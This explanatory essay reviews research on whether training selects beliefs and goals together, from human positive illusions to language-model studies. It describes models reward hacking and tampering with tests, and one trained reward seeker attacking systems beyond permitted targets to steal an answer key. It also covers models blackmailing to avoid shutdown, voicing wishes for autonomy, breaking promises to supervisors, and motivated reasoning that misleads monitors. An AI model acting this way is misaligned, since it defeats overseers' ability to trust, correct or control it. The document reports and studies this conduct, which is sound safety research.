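Some false beliefs result from a breakdown, such as delusions after brain damage. Others are by-products of an otherwise useful system and need not be useful themselves. For instance, a person may mistake a stick for a snake in poor light because human eyesight is limited.

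McKay and Dennett concluded that positive illusions were the best candidates for false beliefs that selection favors. People tend to rate their abilities, their control over events and their prospects more highly than the evidence justifies, and some studies link such optimism to better health. These studies don't settle whether optimism improves health, since healthy people also have more reason to be optimistic.

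If people value success too little, a positive illusion such as overconfidence could compensate by leading them to attempt worthwhile tasks they would otherwise avoid. But a person who enjoyed a challenge would also attempt these tasks, without a false belief. A false belief is harder to replace with a different motive when the belief itself has effects. If confidence intimidates a rival or reduces harmful stress, a person may get the benefit only by believing in their chances. This kind of misbelief doesn't depend on a mistaken goal, so it would be stronger evidence that false beliefs can be useful than that selection shapes goals and beliefs together.

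### Cautious beliefs and cautious choices

Many proposed examples of useful false belief come from error management theory. According to this theory, if one kind of mistake was consistently more harmful than another in the past, evolution would have produced minds biased towards the less harmful mistake. People might therefore overestimate the danger of snakes, or see hostile intentions behind accidents.

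The main objection is that a cautious choice, like the jumpy mouse's, doesn't require a distorted belief. McKay and Dennett themselves suspected that many supposed biases were cautious policies for action. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, give the example of a man who approaches every woman in a bar and is always rejected. He may overestimate his chances, or he may know exactly how poor they are and mind a missed opportunity far more than a rejection.

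Efferson and colleagues tested the effect of unequal costs on 670 people in Zurich. A participant rolled a die in secret to set the state of the world, which was red with probability 1/3 and blue with probability 2/3. The others guessed the state one at a time, each with a private clue that was right 60% of the time. In half the treatments, a right guess always gained 3 francs and a wrong one lost 3. In the rest, the stakes were 6 francs when the state was red, so mistaking red for blue was twice as costly as mistaking blue for red.

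Bayes' rule gives the belief that a perfect reasoner would hold after each clue. If both mistakes are equally bad, guessing red is best when the probability of red is above 1/2. If mistaking red for blue is twice as bad as the reverse, guessing red is best when that probability is above 1/3.

| Clue | Correct probability of red | Best guess with equal costs | Best guess with unequal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
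| Blue | 25% | Blue | Blue |
| Red | 43% | Blue | Red |

The beliefs are the same in both columns, but the best choice after a red clue differs. If the state were red in exactly a third of rounds, people who followed the table would guess red 0% of the time with equal costs and about 47% of the time with unequal costs. People actually guessed red 16.9% and 58.8% of the time. The 42-point increase is close to the predicted 47 points, so accurate beliefs can account for most or all of the effect.

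In both cases, people guessed red more often than they should have according to the table. Random mistakes could explain this when costs were equal. When costs were unequal, guessing red also avoided the largest possible loss, so a strong dislike of losses may have contributed. The experiment recorded people's guesses but not their probability estimates, so it can't rule out some distortion in their beliefs.

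Efferson and colleagues also tried to trigger the supposed human bias toward detecting unseen agents. In half of the treatments, the instructions for the red state said "we will reward you" or "we will punish you" instead of saying that income would rise or fall. The change in wording had no detectable effect on guesses. It may have been too weak to activate the bias, so the result is not strong evidence that the bias doesn't exist.

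### How errors spread without a bias

In some treatments, people could see all the earlier guesses in their group. When the costs were unequal, this made guesses within each group more alike, and some groups settled mainly on red while others did on blue.

A group can settle on the wrong answer even if everyone reasons well. Suppose the correct answer is blue, but the first two people receive red clues and guess red. If the third person assumes that both guesses reflect private clues, the probability of red is about 53% before they see their own clue. A blue clue reduces it to 43%, which is still above the 1/3 threshold for guessing red, so they should guess red too. Everyone after that is in the same position, and their guesses reveal nothing about their own clues. A common false belief is therefore not, by itself, evidence that evolution favoured it.

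Living in a group can also make a bias unnecessary. In the simulations in *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, individuals collected evidence until they had enough to decide whether a signal was there. When missing a real signal was the worse error, individuals who lived alone or in small cooperative groups evolved a bias: they started closer to deciding that the signal was there. Individuals in large cooperative groups did not, because the group was accurate enough without it. This bias could represent either an exaggerated belief or a readiness to act on little evidence, so the simulations don't show which would evolve.

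### How strong a bias has to be

Even a real bias in perception may not lead people far from the truth. Efferson and colleagues modeled people who misread some clues but update their beliefs correctly on what they think they saw. The researchers proved that only a strong enough bias moves the average belief away from the truth from every starting point.

Suppose a walker sees a stick and trusts clues that are right 60% of the time. Without a bias, 40% of clues would wrongly suggest a snake. The table shows the walker's average belief that the stick is a snake after one more clue, calculated from the model.

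| Clues that wrongly suggest a snake | Walker who starts at 30% | Walker who starts at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (no bias) | 29.0% | 67.6% |
| 50% | 30.7% | 69.3% |
| 60% | 32.4% | 71.0% |

With the moderate bias, the walker who was fairly sure the object was a snake still moves slightly towards the truth, while the one who was fairly sure it was a stick moves away from the truth. Efferson and colleagues therefore recommend looking for biases in people whose beliefs are already nearly accurate, because a bias is easiest to detect when it pulls beliefs away from the truth.

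## Experiments on language models

Researchers can come close to changing a single belief in a language model without changing anything else about it, which is hard to do in an animal. A language model gets most of its world model from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the text of a vast collection of documents. In later stages, called post-training, its developers train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to reward some outputs over others.

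Researchers can test joint selection by changing a model's beliefs and measuring which goals it then pursues, or by changing what training rewards and measuring the effect on the claims in the model's output or on what it represents as true. Both tests need a comparison model whose training differed only in that one change, and evidence that the model's beliefs changed and not just its wording.

### Putting a belief into a model

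The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers use one language model to write thousands of news articles, papers and textbook passages that treat a claim as true, then train another model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply training implants such claims in a model. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false claims separately, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model's answers usually fitted the false claim. They still did after the researchers told the model that its training had included something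 false, and after a second model had argued against the claim for four turns.

Stating the false claim in the prompt worked less well. The model used the claim in its tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Editing the model's internal numbers directly did not produce a coherent belief.

Even synthetic documents did not reliably teach models claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage stating it. Slocum and colleagues also found that the model represented such claims differently from things it had learned in the ordinary way. So what a model says in one setting may differ from what it acts on in another, and experimenters have to check both.

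### Documents about how AI systems behave

Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, used this method to change what models believed about AI. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as altering the tests that check a program. One set of documents described Claude, Anthropic's language model, as often doing this, and another described it as never doing so. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking, and words related to the topic were about equally common in both.

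The table shows how often two of the models went on to hack, and how often their written reasoning mentioned seeking reward.

| Model and documents | Reward hacking | Reasoning about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model, no documents | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Largest model, "Claude hacks" | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Largest model, "Claude never hacks" | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, no documents | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Haiku, "Claude hacks" | 7.2% | 4.5% |
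| Haiku, "Claude never hacks" | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Descriptions alone therefore changed behaviour, though not in every case. In one mid-sized model, the documents about hacking did not increase it, and Hu and colleagues do not know why. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst effects and left weaker versions of some others.

The third row is the most interesting for joint selection, because the largest model hacked less while reasoning about reward more. Hu and colleagues note that some of the "never hacks" documents say that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. A model that wanted reward and believed this would behave well, so the goal and the belief would be a compatible pair. But this can't explain much of the fall in hacking, because about 98% of the model's responses contained no reasoning about reward.

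In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of change from the start of training. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, on about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed only in their training text about AI. For two of them, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned (contrary to what the AI's developers intended).

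| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect that extended to scenarios they did not cover, while those about misaligned AI had a small effect limited to the scenarios they covered. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI still made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad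 behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. If so, a belief that pushes a model towards a goal at one stage of training may make that goal easier to remove at the next.

The models were small, and the researchers trained each one only once. Post-training did not include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is now common at the leading laboratories.

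### Is a belief about a character a goal?

Tice and colleagues describe their scenarios as measuring a model's prediction of how an AI assistant will behave, which is a belief. But when the same model is the assistant, its prediction of what the assistant does next determines what it does. This prediction then works much like the preference distribution in active inference, which assigns high probability to the outcomes an agent prefers. The experiments may therefore show that a belief changed a goal, or only that a goal of this kind consists of beliefs about a character.

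In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found signs that a model's behaviour can differ from its beliefs about its character. They trained models on stories about AI systems behaving admirably and on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character Claude is meant to have. After this training, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% in a test where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through further reinforcement learning. However, the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", so they had learned a description of Claude that they did not fully apply to themselves.

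A constitution describes the values a model should have, so the documents may have taught those values directly. The experiment therefore does not cleanly test whether beliefs shape goals.

A better test would give a model a belief about itself and look for goals that the training text never mentions. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes such an experiment by Chua and colleagues (2026), who trained models on text claiming that the models were conscious. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down and a wish for lasting memory and more autonomy, although the training text mentioned none of these preferences. The effect was larger in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 than in two other models. People might expect a conscious machine to want such things, so the models may have taken on the other traits of a familiar character. The preferences were also mostly verbal, since the models remained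 cooperative on practical tasks.

### Telling a model that an exploit is allowed

Reward hacking can lead to misbehaviour on tasks unrelated to the original exploit. Researchers call this wider effect emergent misalignment when it results from training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. The best-known case involving reward hacking comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute and describe the original in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

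MacDiarmid and colleagues started with a pretrained model and told it, either in synthetic documents or in its prompt, about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the program with a signal of success before the tests run. They then rewarded the model for passing tests, which it could do by cheating in these ways. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated evaluations, even though nothing in training had rewarded that behaviour.

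Whether cheating spreads in this way seems to depend partly on what the model has been told about it. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. For example, in *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on programs that pass only the tests provided, using prompts that asked for such programs. In four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour than models trained without the request, and they learned the desired skills about as well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) count the work of MacDiarmid and colleagues among the studies in which such prompts partly prevented misalignment from spreading.

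Compatible pairs offer one explanation. Suppose a model can earn full reward only by using an exploit:

| Goal | Model believes the exploit is forbidden | Model believes the exploit is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions | Avoids it and earns little | Uses it and earns full reward |
| Get a high score by any means | Uses it and earns full reward | Uses it and earns full reward |

If the model believes the exploit is forbidden, training works against the goal of following instructions. If it believes the exploit is allowed, both goals earn the same reward, so training does not favor replacing one with the other. The rewarded action is the same in both cases, so the model's belief determines which goals survive, which is close to what joint selection predicts.

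A simpler explanation is that the prompt leaves the model with less to learn, because a model that already cheats when asked needs little adjustment to cheat in training. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training worked best. This fits the simpler explanation well but doesn't rule out the other, since a prompt that makes a model cheat has presumably also made clear that cheating is wanted.

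Inoculation may also hide a behaviour without preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on GPT-4.1 models trained to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Tan and colleagues had found in 2025 that this instruction reduced emergent misalignment in standard tests. But the inoculated models still misbehaved under various other instructions, including harmless ones. This should not have happened if the instruction had simply protected a good goal, so the models seem to have learned at least partly to behave differently in different contexts.

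### How well the misalignment result holds up

Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment on four openly available models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They trained each on about 70,000 documents describing the exploits, and then with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that the exploits could defeat. For comparison, they ran the same reinforcement learning on other models with the exploits disabled.

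Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The overall misalignment score reached 10% to 13% in the smaller Olmo model and about 6% in the larger one. The increase over the comparison model was statistically clear only for the larger model, because the smaller model drifted slightly towards misalignment even without cheating. Most of the increase came from one evaluation, Frame Colleague. So reward hacking can affect other goals in openly available models too, but the effect is weaker and less consistent than one would expect from the original study.

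In two of the four models, the documents alone increased misalignment, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such increase. Training a model on documents about cheating may therefore change its goals somewhat, even if the model is never rewarded for cheating. Researchers who compare models only after reinforcement learning could wrongly attribute this change to reward.

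Qi, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking on a much larger scale in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026). They trained a model about as large as Anthropic's Opus models on 80 environments that they knew it could exploit. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked systems outside the permitted targets to steal an answer key, which the starting model never did. In its reasoning, it expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, the process that scores its work. Yet it appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or no misaligned way to earn reward.

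The reward process favoured high scores, and the model came to represent and pursue them. Training had thus done something close to turning a revealed goal into an internal one. In goal misgeneralisation, small agents such as the one that ran past the coin instead pursued a feature of the game that happened to accompany reward. A language model can aim at reward itself because pretraining has given it the concept of a grader.

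### Changing the reward and reading the reasons

Fewer experiments start with reward and look for changes in belief. The most direct is in Howe and Carroll's *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025). They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, to reason in writing before it answered, and rewarded a different habit in each of five training runs. One run rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. The other four rewarded it for recommending a risky option, a safe option, an immediate payoff or a delayed one.

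In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training question, and Howe and Carroll trained it on the best and worst of them. The reward depended on the answer and on correct formatting, but not on the content of the reasoning. Afterwards, they tested the model on new questions with a written set of principles that called for the opposite habit. For instance, a model trained to prefer immediate payoffs had instructions to prefer long-term value.

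As training continued, the models followed the principles less often and produced more motivated reasoning, in which they argued for a conclusion chosen in advance. In one case, the principles called for the option with the greatest long-term benefit. The model chose the immediate payoff instead, misreading one principle and playing down another by arguing that it might not need the larger reward in a year. Models trained to take risks found reasons for risk in principles that called for caution, and models trained to be cautious did the reverse.

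A larger model scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers checked 50 of these scores and agreed exactly on 27 and to within one point on 46, so the scoring seems reasonably reliable. The main weakness is that Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once and report no error bars. In four of the five tasks, they also asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it worked through the principles, which encourages it to justify that answer afterwards. When they removed this step, the models followed the principles more often, but motivated reasoning usually still increased, if less smoothly.

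Motivated reasoning can mislead automated systems that check a model's reasoning, but it is different from lying. Howe and Carroll also distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written steps do not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model's written steps could faithfully reflect its reasoning even if that reasoning was biased.

Their experiment shows that reward can change how a model interprets its instructions, but not that it changes what the model believes about the world. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) more directly compares what an assistant claims with what it believes, using 3,600 scenarios in which the truth about some feature was positive, negative or unknown. It estimates the assistant's internal belief from the probabilities the assistant gave to possible answers in a multiple-choice question. It concludes that reinforcement learning from human ratings can make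 assistants more prone to make statements without regard for truth. In that case, reward widens the gap between claims and beliefs, which a study that recorded only the claims could easily mistake for a change in belief.

Multiple-choice probabilities are still outputs, and training may affect them too. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) instead looks for motivated reasoning in a model's internal activity, before and after the model writes its reasoning.

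### Reversing a belief at different stages of training

Suppose a model behaves honestly throughout training. It may want to be honest, or it may want a high score and believe that the grader rewards honesty. Both combinations of goal and belief produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward, so an observer faces the same problem as in the example of Paul and the tiger. Højmark and colleagues distinguish the two by reversing the model's belief about what the grader rewards.

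The researchers used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from a run that taught OpenAI's o3 to solve difficult tasks. These checkpoints had received no safety training. The researchers made two copies of each and trained them on opposite sets of documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other said the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

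| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted, whereas a model that simply wanted to be honest would keep its promise in both cases. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened the goal of satisfying the grader, and the belief then determined how the model acted on that goal.

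Another possible explanation is that the later checkpoint may have absorbed the documents more thoroughly, so that any belief they taught would have had more influence. To check this, the researchers ran tests in which different parties preferred different, harmless programming styles. The grader's influence tended to grow during training, while the influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little when the grader was not involved. This makes the alternative explanation less likely, at least for programming style.

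The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure as a formula. For some feature f, such as a style of loop,

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party does not) − (rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader does not).

If the documents only made the model think about f more often, they would raise both rates and the gap would stay about the same. Højmark and colleagues also tested the measure on models whose goals they knew. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy followed the party it had been trained to favour. Redwood Research had trained another version of the same model to hack rewards, and its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original.

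This study comes closest to changing both beliefs and rewards in one experiment. But the researchers kept the rewards the same and varied the amount of training, and they added the beliefs afterwards, so the beliefs could not influence which goals the training produced.

In a small experiment, Hu and colleagues gave some models the documents about hacking, then used further training to reduce reward-seeking to very low levels in all of them, and only then rewarded hacking in a simple environment. Every model began to hack more, but those that had read that Claude hacks became much more likely to seek reward. The earlier belief had almost no visible effect before hacking was rewarded, but it influenced the goal that later training produced. This is the best evidence from language models for joint selection, though it comes from a toy environment and the researchers call the work preliminary.

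No study has yet varied both what a model believes graders reward and what training actually rewards across a full training run. One could train four models from the beginning, giving two of them documents that say graders reward honesty and the other two documents that say graders reward results. Within each pair, training would actually reward honesty in one model and results in the other. If beliefs and rewards acted separately, each would shift the final goals by the same amount regardless of the other. Under joint selection, the effect of the reward would depend on the belief, and training would also change beliefs that did not match the reward. Existing experiments are much shorter than this. The larger of Hu and colleagues' two sets of documents has 150 million tokens, only 0.03% of the 500 billion that Tice and colleagues used to pretrain a small model.

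### Does a language model need settled beliefs?

Some critics doubt that joint selection applies to language models. They argue that people may need stable beliefs to organise their behaviour, but a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer. If training rewards it for cheating on tests, it can cheat while writing as a security expert, a criminal or someone who takes instructions too literally. On this view, reward shapes what the model does, and the model then produces whatever justification fits.

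Two of the experiments support this. Howe and Carroll's models produced justifications for whichever habit training had rewarded, even when it contradicted their instructions. Golechha and colleagues found that the same cheating could come with very different reasoning. A larger Olmo model trained with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model still cheated, but its written reasoning was often about solving the problem properly. Without the penalty, its reasoning openly discussed the exploit.

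Beliefs are more than convenient justifications if changing them changes behaviour. Højmark and colleagues' late checkpoint kept or broke its promise largely according to what it believed about the grader. The cake-baking model used its false belief in code and calculations where it did not have to justify anything. Both models acted on something they had learned about the world, so they had beliefs in the sense that matters to selection.

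Including reasons in a model's training examples can change its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to do something unethical, and misaligned behaviour in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, it fell to about 3%. The assistant declined in both sets, so the explanations probably account for much of the difference, although the responses may also have differed in other ways.

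The objection therefore applies to many of the justifications that models give, but not to all their beliefs. Howe and Carroll rewarded answers, not the content of the reasoning, so a model could give a distorted reason for the rewarded answer without losing reward. A belief about how graders work or how hot an oven should be can affect many actions, so training has more opportunities to correct it.

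A further test could show whether training distorted the beliefs of Howe and Carroll's models or only their justifications. Researchers could ask the model trained to prefer immediate payoffs to calculate the value of a delayed payment in an unrelated problem. If it undervalued the payment there too, reward would have changed a belief that the model uses elsewhere. If it calculated correctly but still recommended taking the money now, training would have changed its goal, and the model would have produced reasons to support that goal.

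## Whether joint selection makes aligned AI more likely

An aligned AI wants what its developers and users intend. Some proponents of joint selection conclude that it will make such an AI easier to build, because it narrows the range of agents training can produce. This follows only if selection removes a larger share of misaligned agents than of aligned ones.

### Why a narrower range is not enough

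Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training run is equally likely to end with any of 1,000 agents, of which 100 are aligned and 900 are not. The odds of getting an aligned agent are 1:9. If selection rules some of the agents out, the odds become

odds after = odds before × (share of aligned agents kept) / (share of misaligned agents kept).

| Aligned agents kept | Misaligned agents kept | Agents left | Odds of an aligned agent |
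|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10 | 1:9 |
| 10% | 1% | 19 | 10:9 |
| 1% | 10% | 91 | 1:90 |

The first case narrows the range of agents most but leaves the odds of aligned AI unchanged. To judge whether selection makes aligned AI more likely, we therefore need to know which agents it removes, not just how many.

A narrower range of agents could still help researchers by giving them fewer kinds to study. No general theory of selection exists yet, but some proponents hope for one that would predict, from the details of a training process, what world model and goals it tends to produce. Such a theory would be useful even if selection favoured misaligned agents, because developers could then change the process.

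Selection on behaviour has difficulty removing agents that behave well for the wrong reason. Suppose one agent in ten is aligned, and training contains 100 situations in each of which a misaligned agent has a 5% chance of misbehaving and being eliminated. Only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of the misaligned agents survive. If all the aligned agents survive, the odds of an agent being aligned rise from 1:9 to about 19:1. But if one misaligned agent in ten wants a high score, understands what the grader rewards, and never misbehaves in training, the odds rise only to about 1:1. About 95% of the surviving misaligned agents are then of this kind, which is the hardest to detect.

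### Selection for intelligence itself

According to *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, selection tends to favour agents that value intelligence for its own sake. In a passage that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land rejects orthogonality, which he describes as the claim that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence". He thinks drives such as self-preservation and the pursuit of resources come with advanced intelligence and are not just means to other goals.

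The essay accepts that an agent could keep a simple goal, but its main argument is that the effort uses resources, so in a long competition the agent will lose to rivals that pursue intelligence directly. An agent that wants paperclips has to learn enough science and strategy to compete, while keeping a clear idea of what counts as a paperclip as its concepts change. It must go on wanting paperclips after it learns that this goal was an accident of training. It must also refuse changes to itself that would make it more competitive but weaken the goal, and hold off rivals that do not have these burdens.

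Even a small burden could matter if competition lasted long enough. If it reduced an agent's growth factor by 1% per period, after 500 periods the agent would have about 0.7% (0.99⁵⁰⁰) as much as an unburdened rival that started with the same amount. But the size of the burden is unknown, and the agent may be able to postpone most of it by waiting to decide what counts as a paperclip until it starts making them.

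Valuing intelligence for its own sake should also matter less as agents become more capable. For instance, once the simulated birds could plan far enough ahead, they gained nothing from an added reward for trying neglected actions.

The main objection is that an agent with a simple goal may need to win only once. If it starts with a hundred times its rivals' resources and grows 1% more slowly, it stays ahead for about 458 periods, which may be long enough to eliminate them. The essay regards this possibility as the crux. It replies that permanent control is a hard intellectual problem, since the winner must watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants. This shows that the winner must remain intelligent, but not that it must value intelligence for its own sake. Once it has no rivals, selection between agents can no longer remove its goal. The goal could still change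 through copying errors or the agent's own revisions, but the argument does not show that it would become a love of intelligence.

Humans are some evidence for the essay's view. Evolution gave them simple drives to explore and gain status, and they now build particle colliders and study abstract mathematics. This suggests that goals can broaden as minds become more capable. The human example is weaker evidence that goals converge on intelligence, because people also invented birth control and artificial sweeteners, which serve old drives more directly. The essay calls human values weak evidence.

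Selection may not favour intelligence in every environment either. One reader of the essay noted that ants are very successful, and argued that software agents that copy themselves quickly and steal useful parts from each other might outcompete much smarter ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. Simple agents may win if the competition rewards numbers, but intelligent ones have the advantage if it rewards control over the surroundings.

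Even if Land is right, his view is not encouraging for alignment. Human welfare, like paperclips, is an everyday concept that an agent would have to restate as its understanding changed. An agent devoted to human welfare would have to refuse some improvements to itself and would use resources on people that a rival could use to grow. Selection that removed paperclip-makers for these reasons would tend to remove aligned agents too. The essay acknowledges that its argument does not make peaceful coexistence likely.

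The essay lists results that would count against its argument. One would be that increasingly capable models keep their exact training targets even when their concepts change greatly. Another would be that agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments. Researchers could begin to test the second with small simulated agents, though a short simulation would reveal little about competition over very long periods.

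### Shared means without shared ends

Bostrom also predicts that capable agents will seek resources and try to protect themselves, but he doesn't think their final goals must change. His instrumental convergence thesis is that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to cure diseases would both benefit from money, computers and better reasoning. Both would also have reason to avoid being switched off, since neither could finish its work afterwards.

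Learning that an agent seeks these means therefore barely changes the odds that it is aligned. If 90% of aligned agents and 95% of misaligned ones seek resources, observing that an agent seeks them changes the odds of aligned to misaligned from 1:9 to 1:9.5. The thesis narrows the range of likely behaviour but not the range of final goals. It also gives a reason to worry about misaligned agents with harmless-sounding goals, because they could compete with people for resources.

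Land and Bostrom predict much the same behaviour while competition lasts. But once an agent has secured everything it needs, on Bostrom's view it starts making paperclips, while on Land's it keeps improving itself. Evolution did turn means into ends in animals, which like food for its own sake, but in Samuelson and Swinkels's model this happens because the animals' beliefs are unreliable. The precedent is therefore weakest for the highly capable agents Land has in mind.

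Bostrom's view leaves more room for alignment than Land's. If an AI acquired a goal that people endorsed, it would have the same reasons as any other agent to protect that goal. But an AI with a slightly wrong goal would protect it just as firmly, so developers would have to get the goal right before the AI could resist correction.

### Selection before and after release

Selection continues after training, when customers and companies decide which models to use, copy and fund. This resembles natural evolution more closely than training does, because many systems compete and the successful ones spread. It can also favour different behaviour from training. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then lose customers to a rival whose model doesn't refuse.

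*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses an evolutionary model to study agents that must sometimes choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to share a sensitive document that a user urgently wants. All the copies of one agent form a lineage and face the same situation in each generation. A share f of them choose the task and the rest follow the rule. People then reward one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies in the next generation, and the others leave none.

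If people reward the task with probability p, the lineage grows by a factor of m × f with probability p and m × (1 − f) otherwise. Growth multiplies over generations, so the long-run rate depends on the average logarithm:

growth rate = ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

A lineage grows fastest when f = p, that is, when it takes each action exactly as often as people reward it. The table shows the effect when people reward the task 80% of the time and each rewarded copy leaves two copies.

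| Copies that choose the task | Chance that a given copy earns a reward | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | × 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.21 |
| 99% | 79% | × 0.79 |
| 100% | 80% | Dies out the first time people reward conduct |

Always choosing the task gives each copy the best chance of a reward, but it eventually destroys the lineage because all the copies fail together. If people never reward the task in some situation, the fastest-growing lineage never chooses it there, so this kind of selection can produce strict rules as well as compromises.

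### How an agent learns and loses good conduct

The matching result describes the behaviour that selection favours, but not how an agent could acquire it. Brennan and colleagues compare three kinds of policy, one of which always chooses the task. That policy is ideal in a sandbox, their term for a training environment that rewards only finished tasks, but among people it lasts only until they first reward conduct.

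Another policy gives fixed weights to the value of the task, u, and the importance of the rule, v. In their example, the best weights make the probability of choosing the task

1 / (1 + e^−(2.18u − 2.98v)).

One rule in the example has v = 2.5, and people never want the agent to break it. The agent breaks it about 0.5% of the time when u = 1, 29% when u = 3, and over 99% when u = 6. Because the same weights apply in every situation, a valuable enough task can always outweigh the rule.

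The remaining policy learns from people's rewards. If people have rewarded the task k times in n encounters with a situation, the agent next chooses it with probability (1 + k)/(2 + n). With more encounters, that probability approaches the rate at which people reward the task. Brennan and colleagues call this learning socialization when the rewards express human judgements. After 139 encounters in which people never rewarded the task, the agent breaks the rule by choosing it 0.7% of the time, however valuable the task is.

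Later training in a sandbox can undo this. After 1,000 rewards for conduct, half the copies break the rule only after 1,000 rewards for the task, but the first violations appear much sooner. After n sandbox rewards, the chance of a violation is roughly n/1,000 while n is small, and the chances over the first n rewards add up to about n²/2,000. An inspector who checks one random copy at each encounter will therefore probably see a violation within 37 encounters. If a hundred copies run at once and the inspector checks them all, then in the model one will probably break the rule within four encounters. An agent that weights recent rewards more heavily than old ones loses its good conduct even faster.

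Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in the same environment. One type learned to predict which action people would reward. When it kept training on its whole history, it came close to the matching behaviour and broke strict rules 12% of the time after 21 sandbox encounters per situation. When it trained on only the newest example, it broke them more than 97% of the time after 3.5 encounters per situation. Networks trained by reinforcement learning to repeat their own rewarded actions moved towards always choosing whichever action people rewarded more often, rather than matching the reward frequencies. Always choosing that action is best for one copy but dangerous for a lineage.

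This difference matters for alignment because developers often use reinforcement learning to shape a model's conduct. Selection among released copies may favour matching, but the training that produces the copies does not necessarily create it. The networks were also tiny, and nobody has yet shown that language models follow the same pattern.

The matching result depends on the copies succeeding or failing together. In the 80% example, if each copy were judged independently, a lineage would grow fastest by always choosing the task. If the copies were judged together in only half of generations, it would grow fastest by choosing the task 88% of the time. Millions of separate customers may be closer to independent judges, while a regulator that could shut down a whole product is closer to a shared one.

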